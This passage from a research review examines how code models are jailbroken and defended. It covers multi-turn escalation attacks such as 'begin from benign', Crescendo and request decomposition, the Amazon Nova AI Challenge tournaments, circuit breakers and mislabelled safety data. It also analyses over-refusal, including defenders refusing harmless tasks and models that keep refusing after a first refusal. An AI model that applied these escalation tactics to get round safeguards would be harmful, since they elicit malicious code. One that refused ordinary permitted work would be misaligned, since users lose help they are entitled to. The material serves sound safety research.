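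The choice of judge mattered even more. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, the one-try rate against the same DeepSeek model was 83.3% instead of 26.6%. In a sample that people also labelled, their labels matched Llama Guard's on 77.2% of the DeepSeek model's replies and the GPT judge's on only 13.4%. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini's replies, people agreed more often with the GPT judge (91.3%) than with Llama Guard (79.2%). A single judge would therefore have distorted the comparison between the two models, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues warn about.

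### Cisco's test of 15 proprietary models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports a larger test by the technology company Cisco, which sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Newer models have since overtaken those tested.

Cisco sells AI security products, and it presents the findings as a reason to put protection outside the model and as input for one of those products, Cisco AI Defense. Readers therefore have reason to check the method, though Cisco's commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the numbers.

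The effort was unequal because each single prompt had one try, while the multi-turn attacker could read each reply and adapt. The right-hand column below shows how many independent tries at the single-turn rate would reach the multi-turn rate. It is a rough calculation from the formula above, not a result from Cisco.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
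| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | about 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | about 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | about 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | not possible |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | not possible |

Five to ten retries could therefore produce rises this large, even if conversation gave the attacker no benefit. The real number of retries needed would be higher, because some requests never succeed however often the attacker repeats them. So the test cannot rule out that extra attempts caused the rises, but the calculation doesn't prove that they did.

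All three of Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern, resisting multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones by 26 to 35 points. The extra tries an attacker gets in a conversation cannot explain a lower success rate. These models may handle conversations better, or the single prompts may have been harder to resist. Conley and Chang used different sets of prompts for the two tests and chose some of them because they were known to succeed often. They also took the success labels from earlier work without rechecking them.

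Cisco's comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off is much cleaner, because the prompts and the attacker's freedom to adapt were the same each time. Reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47% and of single-turn attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. Unequal effort is unlikely to explain these drops.

### Conversations against equally long series of retries

A better test of the effect of conversation compares gradual build-up with repeated requests over the same number of turns. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this comparison, using the same harmful goals in three conditions. In the first, the attacker makes the request once. In the second, the attacker repeats it after each refusal with small changes in wording. In the third, the attacker starts with safe, related subjects and moves gradually towards the goal,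 in a conversation about as long as the series of retries.

Gradual escalation succeeded most often on every model, and by the widest margin on models with strong safety training. This is the best evidence here that conversation adds something beyond extra attempts. It does not show how much of the gap in MOCHA, MultiBreak or Cisco's test comes from conversation, because those studies used other attacks, models and judges.

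A multi-turn attack may work because the earlier messages make the model more willing to answer the last one, or only because they help the attacker find a last message that works. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) investigates this by removing earlier messages while leaving the attacker's later ones unchanged, to see how much of the history the attack still needs.

### Requests for code and requests for explanation

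Comparisons are even harder for code models. In MultiBreak, breaking into computers was among the categories with the highest attack success rates, at 79% or more, but such a category can include both requests for programs and requests for advice. Young and Moody's May 2026 review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts found the same mixture in collections that researchers use specifically to test code models. The collections also differ in size, from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and in how they sort and label harmful requests. Young and Moody did not calculate a combined refusal rate because it would have had no clear meaning.

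Code models tend to refuse requests to explain harmful techniques more readily than requests for working programs, so the refusal rate on a collection of prompts depends heavily on its mixture of the two. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections by type. Five language models from different companies labelled each prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and the majority decided. This produced 4,748 requests for code, 1,923 for knowledge and four undecided prompts.

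Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge but only 50% of requests for code. Using the real mixtures from three of the collections, it would get these scores:

| Collection | Code | Knowledge | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 50% |
| CySecBench (the part in the bank) | 702 | 1,118 | 78% |
| AdvBench (without the undecided prompts) | 123 | 393 | 84% |

The model behaves identically in all three tests, yet it looks far safer on AdvBench than on RMCBench. The mixture may partly explain why training on MOCHA raised rejection far more on RMCBench than on AdvBench, and it can also distort comparisons of single messages with conversations.

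The labels in the bank appear fairly reliable. At least four of the five judges agreed on 95.0% of the prompts, and Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.767. An earlier panel of five other models labelled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels agreed on 94.45% of them. For RMCBench alone, kappa was slightly below zero even though pairs of judges agreed about 97.5% of the time. Kappa is not very informative when nearly every prompt belongs to one category, because judges would agree almost as often by chance, so Young and Moody report the plain rate of agreement for such collections.

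The models on the panel could agree and still be wrong. They classified each prompt only by the kind of output it requests, not by whether the request was harmful or whether a model should refuse it. About a fifth of the bank comes from Scam2Prompt, whose prompts look like innocent programming requests but can lead a model to put fraudulent web addresses in its code. Refusing them is not clearly the best response, since a model could write the program without such an address.

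The bank also contains no multi-turn conversations. Seven of its collections consist of single prompts, and the eighth tests agents that run code. Young and Moody have not yet added MOCHA. For now, the bank can make single-turn tests of code models more comparable, but researchers can't use it to measure how much harder multi-turn attacks are for models to resist.

### What mislabelled examples teach a model

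Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns from them. If a training example labels a harmless request as harmful and pairs it with a refusal, the model learns to over-refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests, several of which may be mislabelled in this way. One asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

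Mislabelled replies can undermine safety training. Developers often train models on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two well-known sets of such pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred reply was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, because annotators had marked the safer reply even when both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, and some were refusals. A model trained on those pairs would learn to prefer compliance to refusal. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. The shares depend on one judge, but the problem is too widespread to be explained by a few careless annotators.

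When a user requests a harmful program in parts over several turns, a "malicious" label that comes one turn too early trains the model to refuse ordinary programming, and one that comes too late trains it to write another part of the harmful program.

Developers can offset some over-refusal by training on harmless examples that resemble attacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, has the model answer each one four times and trains it on an answer that is not a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If every request had been equally likely to be refused, the model would have refused almost none of them all four times, but it did so for about 9%. The method drops these requests because all four answers are refusals, which leaves nothing suitable to train on, even though the model most needs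 correcting on them.

The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests that contained the same cues as the harmful training prompts. Models trained with the general instructions refused many harmless requests, and those trained with the 248 matched requests refused far fewer. If so few examples can have this effect, a similar number of mislabelled ones could plausibly do as much harm. In a set of 10,000 harmful prompts, an error rate of 5% would mean training the model to refuse 500 harmless requests.

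## The Amazon Nova AI Challenge: attackers and defenders over three tournaments

In 2025, Amazon ran a contest in which university teams attacked and defended versions of a single code model. Every attacker had the same number of conversations and messages, and Amazon scored them all by the same procedure, so their results are easier to compare than those of published attacks. The results also show what happened when defenders kept retraining on the attacks that had succeeded against their models. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account.

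Amazon chose ten teams, five to attack and five to defend. Each defender started from an 8-billion-parameter code model that Amazon had built for the contest. The report of Carnegie Mellon University's defending team, *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable* (Naik, Xie and colleagues), describes the model as intentionally weakly aligned, meaning that Amazon had given it little safety training. Amazon avoided existing open models because attackers would soon have recognised one and studied its weights.

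The attacking teams wrote programs to hold the conversations. In each tournament, every attacker faced every defender in 200 conversations, for a total of 5,000 across 25 pairings. The attacker could send at most five prompts per conversation. Prompts had to be in English or readable code, and code in a reply counted against the defender only if it was Python. Both sides had 45 seconds to produce each message. Neither could use a commercial model during a match, but both could use one beforehand to create training data.

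Amazon shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament so that nobody could prepare for a particular opponent. After the first tournament, the attackers complained that they could not learn enough about each defender from 200 conversations. Amazon then added 200 unscored practice conversations per pairing for the second and third tournaments. Teams could not change their programs by hand between practice and the scored match, but the programs could adapt automatically.

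### An analyser first, then three experts

To detect vulnerable code, the organisers extracted any Python from the defender's replies and ran CodeGuru on it. A conversation counted as a successful attack if CodeGuru found at least one flaw of medium severity or higher, and the attacker earned nothing extra for further flaws.

If CodeGuru found no such flaw, three cybersecurity experts decided by majority vote whether the model had given malicious assistance. Checking every program for malice would have been slow and prone to error, so the experts concentrated on what the attacker had asked for. If a request was openly malicious, or described a task that is malicious in most contexts, any code in the reply counted as a successful attack, even if it was harmless. Detailed explanations of how to carry out an attack also counted.

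In the contest, a model that answered a malicious request with a harmless script lost the point, so the safest course was to refuse outright. The count of malicious assistance therefore partly measures how often models complied with malicious requests, even when the code they wrote was harmless. In ordinary use, an assistant might do better to help with the harmless part of a request.

An attacker could have found one trick that worked and repeated it 200 times. To discourage this, the organisers multiplied each attack success rate by a diversity score:

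attacker's score = attack success rate × (diversity / 100)

Sahai and colleagues calculated diversity by comparing every pair of successful conversations with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of its conversations with a certain defender, but its diversity score was only 60.14, which reduced its overall score to 11.4. Most diversity scores were above 90. Because BLEU compares wording, an attacker could get a high diversity score by expressing the same idea in many ways, so the high scores don't show that the attacks were based on many different ideas. Sahai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure encouraged paraphrasing.

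### The price of being unhelpful

A defender that refused everything would have withstood every attack, so the organisers also tested whether the models remained useful:

defender's score = average defence success rate × (utility / 100)⁴

Utility is the defender's performance on a set of harmless tasks, as a percentage of the original model's performance. The organisers capped it at 100 for each set and averaged the results, so a team gained nothing by making the model more capable than it had been at the start. One defender in the first tournament had an average defence success rate of 75.10% and a utility of 91.91:

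- 91.91 / 100 = 0.9191
- 0.9191⁴ ≈ 0.7136
- 75.10 × 0.7136 ≈ 53.6

This defender lost about 8% of its utility, which lowered its score by more than a quarter because the scoring formula raises utility to the fourth power. A defender that withstands 75% of attacks at full utility would have to withstand about three more in every hundred to make up for losing one percentage point of utility.

The first tournament's results show how much this mattered.

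| Rank | Defence success rate | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.10% | 100.00 | 90.10 |
| 2 | 75.10% | 91.91 | 53.58 |
| 3 | 50.30% | 100.00 | 50.30 |
| 4 | 87.10% | 74.66 | 27.06 |
| 5 | 41.40% | 82.55 | 19.22 |

The fourth-ranked defender withstood 87.1% of the conversations, the second-highest rate, but lost over two-thirds of its score because it had become much less useful. It finished one place behind a defender that withstood barely half of them.

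### Harmless tests that look like attacks

The organisers used several sets of harmless tasks to measure utility. One contained conversations with general cybersecurity questions, such as what types of malware exist, so a model that refused anything containing the word "malware" would lose points. Another required short functions, which a program ran against test cases.

After the second tournament, the organisers began to disguise these programming problems with simple jailbreak techniques that the attackers had used. The tasks were still harmless, but their wording resembled an attack. A defender that had learned to refuse prompts with a particular type of disguise, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role play in 2023, would now refuse ordinary programming problems and lose utility.

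A third set covered everyday tasks that often lead to vulnerable code, such as contacting a server or using a database. Some of its conversations began with malicious requests and ended with a harmless one, like a request for a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model should write the function even if it refused the earlier requests. The organisers wanted to catch models that kept refusing everything after their first refusal.

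This test penalizes defenses that make a model stop cooperating entirely at the first sign of malice. But the right answer is less obvious than in the temperature example when the last request could be part of the task the model has just refused. Decomposition relies on such requests, so a model has to determine whether the new request is related to the refused one.

The attacking teams also contributed harmless examples, and a language model removed those that seemed malicious or ambiguous. Even so, the organisers found it hard to keep their tests up to date as the attacks changed. They recommended that future contests make attackers responsible for some of the utility testing.

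### What changed between January and May

The three tournaments took place in January, March and May 2025. These figures combine the results of all five defenders.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with vulnerable code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Conversations with malicious assistance | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Average defence success rate | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Average utility | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
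| Average defender's score | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |

Conversations with malicious assistance fell by 70% between the first and third tournaments, while those with vulnerable code rose by 7%. The average defence success rate improved by less than five points. The average score rose by 21 points, mostly because the defenders became more useful. In January some defenders had achieved safety by refusing too many harmless requests, but by May nearly all had stopped doing this.

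The drop in malicious assistance probably reflects real progress, but it exaggerates how much harder the models became to persuade. Attackers shifted towards vulnerable code from the second tournament onwards, and the published tables don't give the number of attempts at each goal. Suppose they had tried to get malicious assistance in 2,500 conversations in January and only 1,000 in May. The success rate would then have fallen from 23% to 18%, a much smaller change than the 70% drop in the count. (These numbers of attempts are invented.)

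The labelling also missed some malicious assistance, because the experts reviewed only conversations in which CodeGuru had found no vulnerable code. A conversation containing both failures therefore counted only as vulnerable code. This rule probably explains little of the fall in malicious assistance, because the experts had roughly 4,000 conversations to review in both the first and third tournaments, and the share with malicious assistance fell from about 15% to under 5%. But if attackers increasingly combined malicious requests with code that CodeGuru flagged, more of the malicious assistance would have gone uncounted.

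Sahai and colleagues conclude that vulnerable code was the harder failure to prevent. A secure program and a flawed one can differ in a single detail, and a model cannot avoid writing vulnerable code just by learning which requests to refuse. Muris Sladić, a security researcher on the Czech defending team, also said in an interview with Czech Technical University that the hardest part was keeping vulnerable code out of answers to requests that looked benign.

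Many of these requests were not jailbreaks, because nobody had trained the model to refuse them. The most common flaws in the third tournament were failing to close resources such as files (1,221 findings) and making unsafe calls to the operating system (1,180). Another 254 findings concerned connections without a time limit. Ordinary programmers often make these mistakes. The count of malicious assistance is therefore a better measure of jailbreaks than the count of vulnerable code, which measures how carefully a model programs under pressure.

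### "Begin from benign"

The organisers summed up their lesson about malicious assistance as "begin from benign". Attackers did better when they opened with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually. Sahai and colleagues take this as a sign that current safety training may leave models vulnerable to certain kinds of conversation. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), which announced the winners, goes further and describes multi-turn planning as far more effective than single-turn jailbreaks.

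Neither source gives success rates by number of messages, so the size of the multi-turn advantage is unknown. The attackers also chose their own methods, and the teams that planned whole conversations may have been better at other things too. Gradual attacks may also have stood out later partly because the defenders had already learned to stop the others. Naik and colleagues found that most malicious requests in the first tournament were plain jailbreaks. Defenders could then train on the records of those attacks, and by the second tournament the simpler ones seldom worked.

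Still, the scoring rules help explain why a harmless opening was useful to an attacker. A defender could not safely refuse it, because it would have lost points for refusing the same message in a utility test. It had to answer and then detect, within the next four messages, that the conversation had turned harmful.

### Did the defenders become robust in general?

After each tournament, the teams received the labeled conversations, which the defenders used to improve their systems. Sahai and colleagues report that the defenders became resistant to attacks similar to those from earlier rounds, and they recommend that other developers hold repeated tournaments to make models safer.

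The rankings changed a lot from one tournament to the next, which the organisers attribute to this retraining. The more successful an attack was, the more likely defenders were to train on it. Defenders that had done badly also had more successful attacks to learn from. This gave teams a reason to hold back their best methods, and the organisers suggested holding tournaments more often and averaging the rankings over several of them.

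The third tournament suggests that much of the defenders' resistance was specific to familiar attacks. Four of the five attackers had average success rates between 13% and 26%. The fifth succeeded in 58.7% of its conversations, well above the best rate in either earlier tournament (44.2% and 37.7%).

| Defender's rank | Success rate of the strongest attacker | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
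| 1 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 42.6% |

The second-ranked defender withstood 95% of the conversations with four attackers and only about a third of those with the strongest one. Anyone who had tested it against the other four would have thought it very secure. (The third-ranked defender's figures are somewhat too high because 119 of its sessions failed, apparently for technical reasons, and counted as successful attacks.)

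Nearly all the strongest attacker's successes involved vulnerable code. It obtained malicious assistance in only 31 of its 1,000 conversations, although the experts never examined the 529 in which CodeGuru had found a flaw. The two best defenders gave malicious assistance in seven of their 2,000 conversations with all attackers. The evidence for broader robustness is therefore stronger for malicious assistance than for vulnerable code, because the defenders resisted five differently designed programs that had practice rounds to adapt. But those programs came from the same five teams throughout, never sent more than five messages per conversation, and increasingly sought vulnerable code instead.

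The effect of retraining is also hard to isolate, because teams changed their filters, instructions and training methods at the same time. Running the May attacks against the January defenders, and the January attacks against the May defenders, would have separated improvements in defence from changes in the attacks, but Sahai and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Carnegie Mellon's four-part system

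The Carnegie Mellon team's defence had four stages. An input filter blocked openly malicious requests. A model called the deliberative moderator then reasoned about each remaining request and either answered or refused. A second model, the refiner, looked for flaws in any code in the answer and repaired them. Finally, a simple program searched the code for the most common flaws that had slipped through.

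Naik and colleagues used separate models for refusing malicious requests and repairing code because earlier work had found that combining many defences in one model made it worse at following instructions. The refiner can also see the finished program, whereas a model writing code from beginning to end may open a file before determining how the rest of the program will use and close it. This design is slower because two large models have to run one after the other.

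The team trained the moderator with deliberative alignment, which is also the basis of PurpCode's rule learning. The team took attackers' messages from the tournament records and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write five new versions of each. One version moved to a related subject, and the other four made the request more complicated. A teacher model with access to written safety rules then produced the reasoning and replies for the moderator to imitate.

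The team compared versions of the moderator trained on different tournaments and rules. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Programming problems solved | Security questions answered | Safe replies to replayed attacks | Reduction in code flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.2 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 0 |
| First tournament, rules on malicious requests only | 56.8 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 92.3 |
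| Second tournament, with secure-coding rules | 68.8 | 98.4 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| Both tournaments, with secure-coding rules | 64.4 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 |

Training on the second tournament's attacks alone produced most of the gain in safety. Adding the first tournament's attacks raised the share of safe replies by about one point but lowered the programming score by more than four, so the team deployed the version trained only on the second. The safety test replayed records from the same two tournaments used for training, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle new attacks. Like MOCHA's scripted conversations, the replayed messages couldn't adapt to the model's answers.

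The version trained only with rules about malicious requests had 92.3% fewer flaws in its code, although those rules don't cover secure coding. Naik and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of safety are linked. Refusals could account for some of the reduction, because a reply without code contains no flaws.

The team trained the refiner on flawed programs paired with secure repairs. To collect them, it scanned a million files of public code with CodeGuru, turned the flawed pieces into prompts, and gave those prompts to its own models. It kept the answers that CodeGuru flagged, so that the refiner would train on mistakes the contest model makes. Another language model then repaired the code, using CodeGuru's report as a guide. About a quarter of the repairs failed, and the model tried those a second time. The final set contained about 32,000 repairs and 3,000 programs that needed none, which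 taught the refiner to leave secure code alone.

The team reports that its system had a defence success rate of about 86.6% and a utility of 97.5 in the second tournament. These figures match those of the defender that finished second with 78.1 points. That defender withstood more attacks than the winner, which scored 79.2, but lost first place because its utility was 2.5 points short of 100.

The input filter did less well in the contest than on the team's own test, where 94% of the requests it blocked were malicious and it caught 69.8% of all malicious requests. It flagged only 5–7% of conversations in the tournaments, and the team concluded that the tournament conversations differed considerably from its test data. When the team replayed practice conversations, the filter reduced the flaws reported by CodeGuru by more than 30%, because it blocked some requests to use Python's `os` library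 in ways that lead to unsafe system calls. This helped in the contest, but a programmer with a legitimate use for the library would prefer secure code to a refusal. The filter was left out of the finals, where the team had enough computing power to do without a quick first check.

### When more attacks stopped helping

In the third tournament, attackers had raised their success rate for malicious assistance to around 3%, so the team created new versions of their messages and trained the moderator on them as before. This time the moderator's performance fell in all areas. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to overfit or to forget earlier skills.

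They switched to reinforcement learning with GRPO. For a harmless reply, the reward was

m × (a / 5) × min(1, 800 / x) − v

Here a is a judge's rating of the reply's helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and x is the reply's length in tokens. The factor m is 1 if the reply and a reference answer both include code or both omit it, and 0.5 otherwise. The last term, v, is 1 if CodeGuru finds a flaw and 0 if not. A harmful reply earned −1, or −2 if it also contained a flaw.

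Carnegie Mellon's team gave a fully helpful, secure answer a reward of 1 if it was up to 800 tokens long and 0.5 if it ran to 1,600. The team added this length penalty because the model had started writing longer replies, which the checkers flagged less often. A refusal where the reference contained code could earn as little as 0.1, whereas PurpCode gave 0.8 for refusing a secure-coding task, so Carnegie Mellon's model had less to gain from avoiding difficult work.

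In the first attempt, nearly 90% of the prompts had zero advantage, so the model learned nothing from them. The moderator already handled about 90% of the data well. The model's score on programming problems also dropped by 10%. The team responded by balancing malicious and benign prompts, adding every conversation that had produced vulnerable code, and including 848 harmless tasks with a separate reward. On those tasks, the model earned 1.5 points for solving a problem that the previous version had failed and lost 1 point for failing one that the previous version had solved. The new model lost almost no utility, but 87.5% of the prompts still had zero advantage.

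The team had thousands of recorded attacks, but by the third round only about one prompt in eight was still useful. New attacks from the opposing teams would have helped more than more variations of the old ones.

The team trained the moderator only on single messages, although every match allowed five. The safety rules ran to more than 2,000 tokens and the prompts were long, so full conversations would have made the training examples unwieldy. When the team did train on conversations, the model's reasoning and general performance got much worse. Naik and colleagues recognised that training on single messages left the system exposed to harmless-looking messages that add up to something malicious. But they saw few such failures in the second tournament, and took this as a sign that some resistance carries over from single messages to conversations. Their system gave malicious assistance in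 15 of 1,000 conversations in that tournament, which supports their view for the attacks used in that round.

### Other defences and the finals

All five defending teams used language models to generate training data, and most trained their models to reason before answering. They differed mainly in what they built around the model:

- Czech Technical University used a classifier to sort requests into benign, malicious and borderline, and changed the main model's instructions accordingly. If a check found the answer unsafe, the system tried once more.
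- Columbia University trained a model to answer or refuse, then passed its answers through a guard against malicious content and a model that repaired flaws. A language model had written small Python programs to detect those flaws, and their findings served as hints for the repairs.
- Virginia Tech relied mostly on data, including new examples based on its own failures in the tournaments. It trained one model for malicious requests and another for vulnerable code, and ran them in sequence.
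- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign applied the PurpCode recipe and added simple rules for checking inputs and outputs.

Several attacking teams wrote planning programs that chose among types of attack based on what had worked before. Many also used a language model to judge the defender's replies and guide the next message.

Four attackers and four defenders met in the finals in June 2025. After another automated tournament, eight human experts attacked the defenders by hand, judged how useful they were, and reviewed a sample of the automated attacks for originality. Illinois was the winning defender and Purdue University the winning attacker. The Czech team came second, although Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) reports that the team had won the previous round. The organisers' paper doesn't give the scores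 from the finals, so it is unclear whether the automated matches or the human experts decided the winners.

### The 2026 contest

Amazon changed the task for the second contest. In its 2026 rules, Amazon (2025) asks teams to build assistants that extend complete web applications over several turns. Amazon (2026) explains that AI programming has moved from generating pieces of code to using agents that plan, build and test changes across whole projects.

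Each tournament has two phases. In the build phase, simulated users, some harmless and some malicious, ask the assistants to complete specified tasks, and automated tests check whether the new features work. In the validation phase, the attacking teams' programs search the finished applications for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Automated tests and human evaluators then score what the programs find.

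Attackers now have to find and exploit a weakness in a running application, whereas in 2025 they could score whenever CodeGuru flagged a line of code. A connection without a time limit, for example, would presumably count only if an attacker could exploit it. The defenders therefore have less reason to train their models to pass one analyser's checks.

The teams' roles overlap more than before. Defenders build the malicious users that test their rivals' assistants, and attackers build the harmless users. Attackers now share responsibility for testing usefulness, much as the 2025 organisers had recommended, because their rankings depend partly on whether the assistants complete the tasks. The schedule is also closer to the organisers' advice, with six tournament rounds planned between March and August, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI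 Challenge*.

Amazon scheduled the finals for September 2026 and planned to announce the winners in October, but the results do not seem to have been published as of early December. They may be more informative about vulnerable code than about refusals, because the rules rank defenders by whether their applications work and withstand attack, and don't describe a separate score for refusing to write malicious software.

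## Why training on single prompts carries over poorly to conversations

By 2024, several research groups had built defences that stopped nearly every automated jailbreak they were tested against, but most of the tests used single messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human attackers, who could send as many messages as they liked. Nearly all of the attackers had tested commercial models before release.

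All four defences protected the same small open model, Llama-3-8B. The attackers tried 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Up to three people spent 30 minutes each on a goal, without seeing one another's attempts. A success counted only after another person and then GPT-4o confirmed it. These are the attack success rates, in per cent.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human attackers |
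|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers and other methods) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

The usually quoted result is that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. This is true of Cygnet and latent adversarial training, but circuit breakers held up somewhat better against people, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. The two kinds of test also rank the defences differently, since Cygnet looked safer than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but did worse against people. The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

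Besides allowing more messages, the experiment replaced automated attacks with human attackers, who could vary their approach within the half hour. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a like-for-like comparison, and suggest testing human attackers who are limited to one message. Still, about 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench goals needed more than one message. The study shows that low success rates for automated single-turn attacks are weak evidence of safety in a chat window, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from conversation.

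The team published its successful attacks as a data set of 537 conversations containing 2,912 messages. Before publication, it removed many conversations about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry on legal advice, so the set is less useful to developers of code models.

### Circuit breakers

A model turns each token of text into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B), called a representation, and revises it layer by layer. Ordinary safety training rewards or penalises the words the model outputs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train the representations themselves, so that if the model starts to write something harmful, its output becomes incoherent.

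The method needs two collections of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its representations with those of the model in training. For a harmful reply, the quantity to minimise is

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old and h_new are the two models' representations of the same text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Training therefore turns the new representation until it has nothing in common with the old one. The maximum stops it from turning any further.

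For ordinary text, the developer minimises the distance between h_old and h_new so that the model handles it as before. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful text and ends with equal weight on harmful and ordinary text. Afterwards, if the model begins a harmful answer, it often breaks off into gibberish.

Across nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack, circuit breakers cut the average success rate against Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues argued that the defence does not need to anticipate particular attacks, because a harmful answer has the same kind of representation whatever attack produced it. They also found it practical to delete the users' requests from the harmful examples and train on the replies alone.

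The human attacks are evidence against that argument, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated the defence's robustness.

Li and colleagues' attackers also complained about over-refusal. One reported that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish as soon as it mentioned disease, and that the rest of the conversation was then useless. These complaints are a few people's impressions, not a measured rate. But a good score on XSTest, an over-refusal test, would be weak evidence against them, because Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the ordinary text they trained on.

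### How a conversation changes a model's representations

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied the model's internal representations to see why circuit breakers fail in conversations. An automated version of Crescendo, a gradually escalating attack, succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers thus reduced Crescendo's success rate by only about a sixth, after reducing that of single-turn attacks by a factor of ten.

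The team then trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's representations. They trained it on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and it classified more than 99% of new ones correctly. Because automated judges had proved unreliable, the researchers made five successful attack conversations by hand. They kept the wording of the final, harmful reply in each conversation fixed and varied how many of the preceding exchanges they gave the model.

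The probe classed fewer tokens of the reply as harmful when the model was given more of the conversation. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came when the model was given the last two exchanges instead of only the last one. When the model was given the whole conversation, the probe classed most of the harmful reply as harmless. When the researchers replaced the conversation with an open request for the same thing, the share of tokens classed as harmful rose again.

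No single message in an escalating attack is openly harmful, so the model's representations may stay in the region it associates with ordinary text, and it keeps helping. By the last message, the conversation history contains everything needed for the harmful answer.

Presenting the whole conversation as one long user message made almost no difference, so in these cases the content of the history mattered, not its division into turns. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and hardly changed it in others, so the replies seem to help the attack, but not always.

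Since the words of the reply never changed, the history must have caused the shift in the representations. It is less certain that the shift caused the model to comply. Establishing that would require altering the representations directly and seeing whether the model then refused. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only successful attacks, so they could not check whether the representations looked different when an attack failed. They also acknowledge that the probe, which was trained on single exchanges, may have picked up some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. Putting an unrelated, harmless conversation before the same reply would have been a useful control.

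The explanation is stronger for circuit breakers, because they act on representations by design. They are trained to interrupt text whose representation resembles those of the harmful training examples. If a conversation shifts the same text's representation away from those examples, the defence is unlikely to trigger. Still, the evidence comes from five conversations, one kind of attack and two versions of one small model.

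### What makes conversations hard to train on

The obvious remedy is to train on conversations, but this raises several problems that single prompts don't.

**The right reply to a message depends on the earlier turns.** This is why MOCHA labels every turn. It also makes good coverage hard to achieve. A thousand different messages make a thousand single prompts, a million ordered pairs if repeats count, and a billion sequences of three, so any data set can cover only a tiny part of the possible conversations.

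**Recorded conversations go out of date.** PurpCode's stored attacks had this problem because their messages responded to another model's replies. If a model could answer each message in one of three ways, four messages could lead to 81 different conversations, and a recording contains only one. The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Suppose a recording shows a model gradually giving in over five turns. A better-trained model would have objected at the second turn, and the user would then have said something else, which the recording doesn't include.

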